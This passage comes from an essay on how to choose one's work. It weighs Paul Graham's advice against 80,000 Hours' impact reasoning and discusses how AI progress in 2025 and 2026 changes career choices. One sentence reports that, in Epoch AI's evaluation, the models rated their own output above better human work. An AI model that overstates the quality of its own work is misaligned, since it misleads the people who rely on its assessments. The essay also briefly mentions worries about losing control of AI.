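Graham leaves makers free to choose their work as long as it does no net harm, whereas 80,000 Hours asks people to choose the option that does the most good, within limits on harm. In *Notes on effective altruism*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2022) explains why he hesitates over the second approach as a sympathetic outsider. He credits the movement with a remarkable amount of direct good and finds its philosophy of life inspiring, but he wrote the notes partly to work out why he found the mindset so foreign.

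He worries, among other things, that people who try to maximise good overlook value that is hard to measure and describe, and that they neglect creativity. He would prefer a philosophy of life with more kinds of value and more awareness of the limits of calculation. The programmer's table has this weakness. While building her tool, she might find a way to interpret unsteady movements that helps someone design better surgical instruments, but the table counts this possibility as zero because she has no number for it.

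An effective altruist can reply that she should enter a rough number, because a year she spends on one project is a year she can't spend on another, whether or not she compares them. 80,000 Hours also warns against single-minded maximising, saying that the world is too complex for any simple goal to capture everything that matters, and recommends actions that look good from many perspectives. This defence is reasonable, but making it means accepting much of Nielsen's point. If a score leaves out things that matter, a modest difference in scores should not settle anyone's career. The gap between 9,000 and 4,000 invented hours is modest in this sense, but it would take a great deal of illegible value to outweigh a hundredfold difference in what health programmes achieve for the same money.

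Nielsen also thinks effective altruism is too centralised and too focused on absolute advantage, which means being better at something than other people. The alternative is comparative advantage, where people do the work for which they give up least. 80,000 Hours defines personal fit by comparison with the typical person in a field, which is absolute advantage. A brilliant economist might also make an above-average biologist, but switching would still be a waste. 80,000 Hours avoids this mistake in practice. *Want to do good?*, an older chapter of its guide, advises the successful economist to apply economics to a pressing problem, and adds that a good enough fit can justify choosing a less pressing problem.

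The worry about centralisation is harder to answer. 80,000 Hours has more than 500,000 newsletter subscribers, and if its ranking is wrong, many people may make the same mistake. People who follow their own curiosity make different mistakes, and a few of them may find something that no central ranking would have included. This is probably the strongest argument for Graham's method as advice to a whole society, but it is weakened by the fact that curiosity is not very independent either. People tend to get interested in what their friends are discussing, which is why there are dozens of budgeting apps but no organisation specialised in removing lead before LEEP.

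### Making for its own sake

80,000 Hours measures a career's impact by how many people or other beings it helps, how much, and for how long. By that measure, Archimedes' theorem was worth only the pleasure it gave until someone found a use for it. Graham, however, seems to value such work whether or not it is useful.

An effective altruist can value the theorem. Discoveries accumulate and other people can use them at almost no cost, and 80,000 Hours gives both facts as reasons to do research. Music and novels also count, because of what they do for their audiences. So the methods disagree only about what value a thing has if it benefits nobody. The best argument for counting only effects is that few people would let a child die of malaria for the sake of that value.

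Graham can reply that his third principle is not a duty, so it does not compete with the duty to help people. A person can reasonably want both to help and to live to their full potential. 80,000 Hours allows for this, since it says that people have many priorities besides impact. But neither Graham nor 80,000 Hours answers the hardest question for someone with only one career, which is how much good they may give up to make something beautiful and useless.

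## Choosing work when AI also makes new things

When Graham published *What to Do* in March 2025, one reader on Hacker News had hoped from the title that it would say what to do now, when so many pursuits seemed overshadowed by the possibility that a model might do the same thing within six months. Someone replied that this left six months to become one of the last humans to do it before AI could, then added more seriously that everyone has limited years for the things they want to do. The essay doesn't address the reader's question, but Graham and several others have since given advice that does.

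### What the advisers recommend

On 5 August 2025 Graham posted that "AI is good at scutwork", meaning routine, menial tasks (Osher, *AI Is Good at Scutwork*, 2025). In a longer post, which Quotewise reproduces, he says it may be a mistake to ask which occupations are safest from AI. He argues that AI "in its current form" is good at a way of working rather than at particular jobs, so people should avoid working that way. According to Briefly's *Paul Graham's guide to how you can save your job from AI*, which condenses a Business Insider article, he thinks lower-level programming jobs are "already disappearing" and that people need a deep interest in their field to rise above scutwork.

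Employers give scutwork to beginners, and beginners learn from it. A junior programmer who spends a year fixing small bugs learns how the whole system works. If AI fixes the bugs, she needs another way to learn. One possibility comes from Graham, who said in August 2026 that if he were 17 now, he would learn to build language models from scratch. A teenager's model will be much worse than the ones already on sale, so the reason to build it must be to learn.

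Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that automation lowers the value of the skills AI has and raises the value of the skills it lacks. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* recommends skills that meet at least two of four conditions: they are hard for AI, people need them to put AI to use, they produce things people would buy much more of, and they take others a long time to learn. A tailor's skill at making bespoke Neapolitan suits meets the first condition, but better AI doesn't make it more useful. Demand for electricians who specialise in data centres, however, grows with AI. In Virginia, where companies are building many data centres, electricians earn 37% more than the national average.

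80,000 Hours expects AI to have the most trouble with tasks that have no clear instructions or measurable outcomes and that take years to show success. Its examples include building a company and choosing which scientific problems to work on. Developers train models by grading their attempts at a task, and nobody can quickly grade a decision about a company's strategy.

In *A New Year’s letter to a young person* (Silicon Continent, January 2026), the economist Luis Garicano also tells readers to take the messy job, but for a different reason. He thinks AI makes textbook knowledge easy to get but can't supply local knowledge or get things done in a particular place. He describes a head of engineering who decides whom to hire and which machines to buy, and then has to persuade workers and managers to accept the changes. AI could do most of the individual tasks in her job and still be unable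 to walk the factory floor and convince a manager to redesign a process. He warns that people with single-task jobs will become more and more productive until their work is worth nothing.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gives the advice that sounds most like Graham's. In *I think this is a great time to go do the new thing*, Moore (2026) reports Altman telling people entering work that they need to try something different to stand out against AI. At Y Combinator's AI Startup School that year, several speakers, including Altman, said there had never been a better time to start a startup. According to an attendee writing for the law firm Fredrikson, their reasons were that AI weakens the advantage of established companies and that a few people with AI agents can do more than ever. But other founders can use the same agents, so a product may not stay new for long.

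All four have a financial interest in what they say. OpenAI earns money when founders use its models, and Summify's *Paul Graham On Startups, Ambition, and Great Founders*, a summary of Graham's September 2026 interview with Y Combinator, mentions startups that spend tens of thousands of dollars a day on computing. Graham's firm, Y Combinator, described its batch in mid-2025 as 70% focused on AI. An investor in hundreds of startups can do well even if most of them fail, but a founder has only one, which is a reason for young people to discount this encouragement somewhat. Todd has a careers book published by Penguin Random House, and Garicano is writing a book on AI and the organisation of work. They have less at stake, but both benefit if readers believe that a well-informed person can stay ahead of AI.

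### How their assumptions fared in 2026

Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, wrote that language models were "still not great at novel conceptual insights", though he thought they might soon make original contributions by generating huge numbers of ideas. 80,000 Hours' guide still has a note saying that AI can't yet have such insights. In mathematics, that is no longer true. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, as Live Science (2026) reports in *Why would you ruin your career?*

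A month later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best answers to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Generating ideas in bulk does not explain all of these results either. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found the AI's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another old problem.

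Todd's explanation has held up better than his prediction. He said that AI would improve fastest where a computer can check the answer, and proofs are the clearest case. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work, where no such check exists. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also rated their own output above better human work.

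The two sets of results are consistent if a proof checker does for a model what judgement does for a good researcher, rejecting attempts until one works. Without a checker, a model has to detect its own weak ideas, and the models in Epoch AI's work were poor at that. This evidence comes from only one organisation, but it supports 80,000 Hours' claim that research taste will become more valuable.

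Graham's line between scutwork and everything else seems to have held up less well. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Clients had paid professionals for this work, so much of it was presumably not menial. Graham did limit his claim to AI in its current form, but that form lasted about a year. A student who starts a three-year degree to learn what AI can't do today therefore takes a considerable risk.

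Freelance projects come with a client who has already decided what to ask for, so the index provides little evidence about whether AI can find a problem worth solving, such as the trouble people with hand tremors have using online forms. It doesn't test Garicano's factory floor either. The best evidence for his view comes from science. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), working with Google, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for *AI in Science*. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, but 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. *AI in Science* concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking. Many of those stages need equipment, samples and patients, and go wrong in ways textbooks don't cover.

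Graham seems to have noticed this unevenness. In the September interview, according to Summify, he called artificial general intelligence a "smear" rather than a finish line, because AI can do very hard mathematics and still fail to find out when a restaurant opens. This unevenness is a better guide to choosing work than the word "scutwork", since AI can fail even at menial tasks like looking up opening hours.

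### If making things matters for its benefits

Graham says to make good new things because they usually help people and because making them is the best proof of having thought well. AI affects these two reasons differently.

On the first, AI may reduce a maker's counterfactual impact, because someone else could soon make the same thing with a model. One commenter on Hacker News already thought that ideas feel destined, and that if one person doesn't have an idea, another eventually will. But it matters how long "eventually" is. If a new thing would have appeared later anyway, then

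counterfactual impact = benefit per year × years until it would have appeared anyway

Suppose a drug would save 100,000 lives a year, and a human team finds it six months before a model would. The team's lead saves 50,000 people, so the Hacker News reader's worry is a poor reason to give up urgent work. The same lead would matter much less for a theorem with no uses.

It is a better reason for the hypothetical programmer to reconsider her tool for people with tremors. In the invented figures from before, the tool has a 5% chance of saving 200,000 hours a year. If a model would build it within six months anyway, she can expect to save 5,000 hours in total, as much as the hospital job saves in fifteen months. But she can use the models too, and if she can build six such tools in the time one used to take, the expected total rises to 30,000 hours. She would then need to find six problems as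 good as the first, which she found only because of her father.

Silicon Continent gives an example of how much one person can now build with AI. The Israeli programmer Maor Shlomo built Base44, a tool for making apps, as a side project with no employees and about $15,000 of his own money. An AI model wrote 90% of the code for the part that users see. Within six months he had more than 250,000 users, and Wix bought Base44 for $80 million. Shlomo, like Raymond Chandler, is an example chosen because he succeeded. The price also doesn't measure his counterfactual impact, since other companies sell similar tools.

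The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster experienced both effects within about ten weeks. He and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had unpublished work on Navier–Stokes when OpenAI announced its solution. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about it, while OpenAI denies having seen the work. Whoever is right, AI agents had reached a major result before the two, who were close to it, could publish. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the harder case with no outside force, also relying heavily on AI.

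Even a very capable model won't be used for everything it can do. The economics paper *We Won't Be Missed*, quoted in Fortune (2026), describes a world where AI can do all human work but computing power is scarce. The owners of that computing power might use it for bottlenecks to future progress, such as fusion energy or defence against asteroids, "leaving large parts of the labor market unchanged". Someone choosing work therefore has reason to ask whether anyone would use a model for it. On this account, the tremor tool could stay neglected for years after a model became able to build it. But computing power would go to the largest problems first, which is a difficulty for a method that sends people to them. For now those problems still need people, and 80,000 Hours expects the most important years to come before AI can do everything.

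### If making things is proof of thought

In 2025 Graham could treat a new thing as evidence that its maker had thought, because making something new required thought that copying might not. AI breaks this connection, since a person can now ask for a new theorem, song or app and receive one without understanding it. One Hacker News commenter raised several hard cases about who counts as a builder, including someone who wraps a language model in a web app. The app may be useful, but it proves little about how well its maker can think.

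A product made largely by AI can still show that its maker thought well. Buckmaster and Alpöge had to choose a problem and decide which approaches deserved more effort, and mathematicians can judge those choices. The dispute over the earlier proof shows that people care whose idea it was even when a computer has checked the result. But outsiders will find it harder to tell how much of the thinking the maker did, and Graham's test worked well partly because anyone could apply it by looking at the product.

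If thinking is what matters, newness matters less than Graham supposed. A student who works out Archimedes' theorem about the sphere and the cylinder without help has made nothing new, but she has thought better than someone who publishes a new theorem that a model found for him. Graham's suggestion that a 17-year-old build language models from scratch fits the student's case much better than it fits his essay, in which copies don't count.

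AI also weakens Graham's case for preferring making to criticism, which depended on first steps being rare. Models can now take many first steps easily, but in Epoch AI's tests they were bad at telling which ones were good. Moshkovitz did not produce the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but needed years of thought to be able to recognise what was new in it. Such judgement is now a better sign of having thought well than many new products are. Its value also supports Garicano's advice to build deep knowledge of a field over 80,000 Hours' preference for skills that people can learn quickly, although 80,000 Hours reasonably says that eight years of medical school have become a riskier choice.

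Graham could appeal to the idea of living to one's full potential, which doesn't depend on what anyone else can do. A person who thinks as hard as she can has used her abilities, even if a model would have finished sooner. The principle would then still hold for people who enjoy the work, but it gives them no reason to expect a salary for it. Garicano advises readers to cultivate sources of meaning outside their jobs, and his first choice of hobby is starting a blog.

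### Whether helping people matters more

If AI makes new things cheaply, perhaps people should turn to Graham's first two principles, helping people and taking care of the world. Garicano expects jobs that depend on empathy and care to become the economy's "luxury goods", with higher wages funded by the wealth AI creates. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Todd describes a model by Epoch AI in which wages rise about tenfold and then crash once AI can do every task. If people remain necessary for just 1% of tasks, wages keep rising, because everyone works on that 1%. Todd thinks that 1% might include jobs where customers want a human, such as looking after children.

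The forecast depends on how strongly people hold that preference, and Todd himself has doubts. Most couples would rather have a live musician at their wedding, he notes, but most play a recording because it is much cheaper. Therapy was once a standard example of work that needed a human, and it is now a popular use of AI. Even if humans keep the work, it may not pay well. The British government effectively sets nurses' pay, so a richer economy doesn't automatically raise it. One Hacker News commenter who defended maintenance workers conceded that AI might someday do all of their work and build all the new things too.

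A better argument for the first principle is that Graham calls it a duty. A man still owes his sick father a visit even if a machine could keep the father company. Duties like this don't depend on being the best person available, but the benefits of making something often do. So people who chose making mainly for its benefits have more reason to reconsider than people who chose care.

The case for the second principle is stronger. Graham thinks people began to care for the world because they could ruin it. If so, they should care more once AI gives them new ways to ruin it. Todd mainly worries that people will lose control of AI systems, or that a few people will use them to gain extreme power. He stresses that organisations in the field need managers, lawyers, writers and people who understand government as well as programmers. Even a small chance of ruin justifies some people devoting their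 whole careers to preventing it, though someone who thinks these dangers unlikely will give the argument less weight.

Ordinary makers also have more to take care of. Graham's condition that new things do no net harm was easier to meet when making them was slow, because a person who spent a year on one tool had time to notice its faults. If the programmer has agents build six tools in a year, any of them could leak its users' bank passwords. The agents will probably find some of the faults, but she still has to decide whether each tool is safe enough to give to her father.
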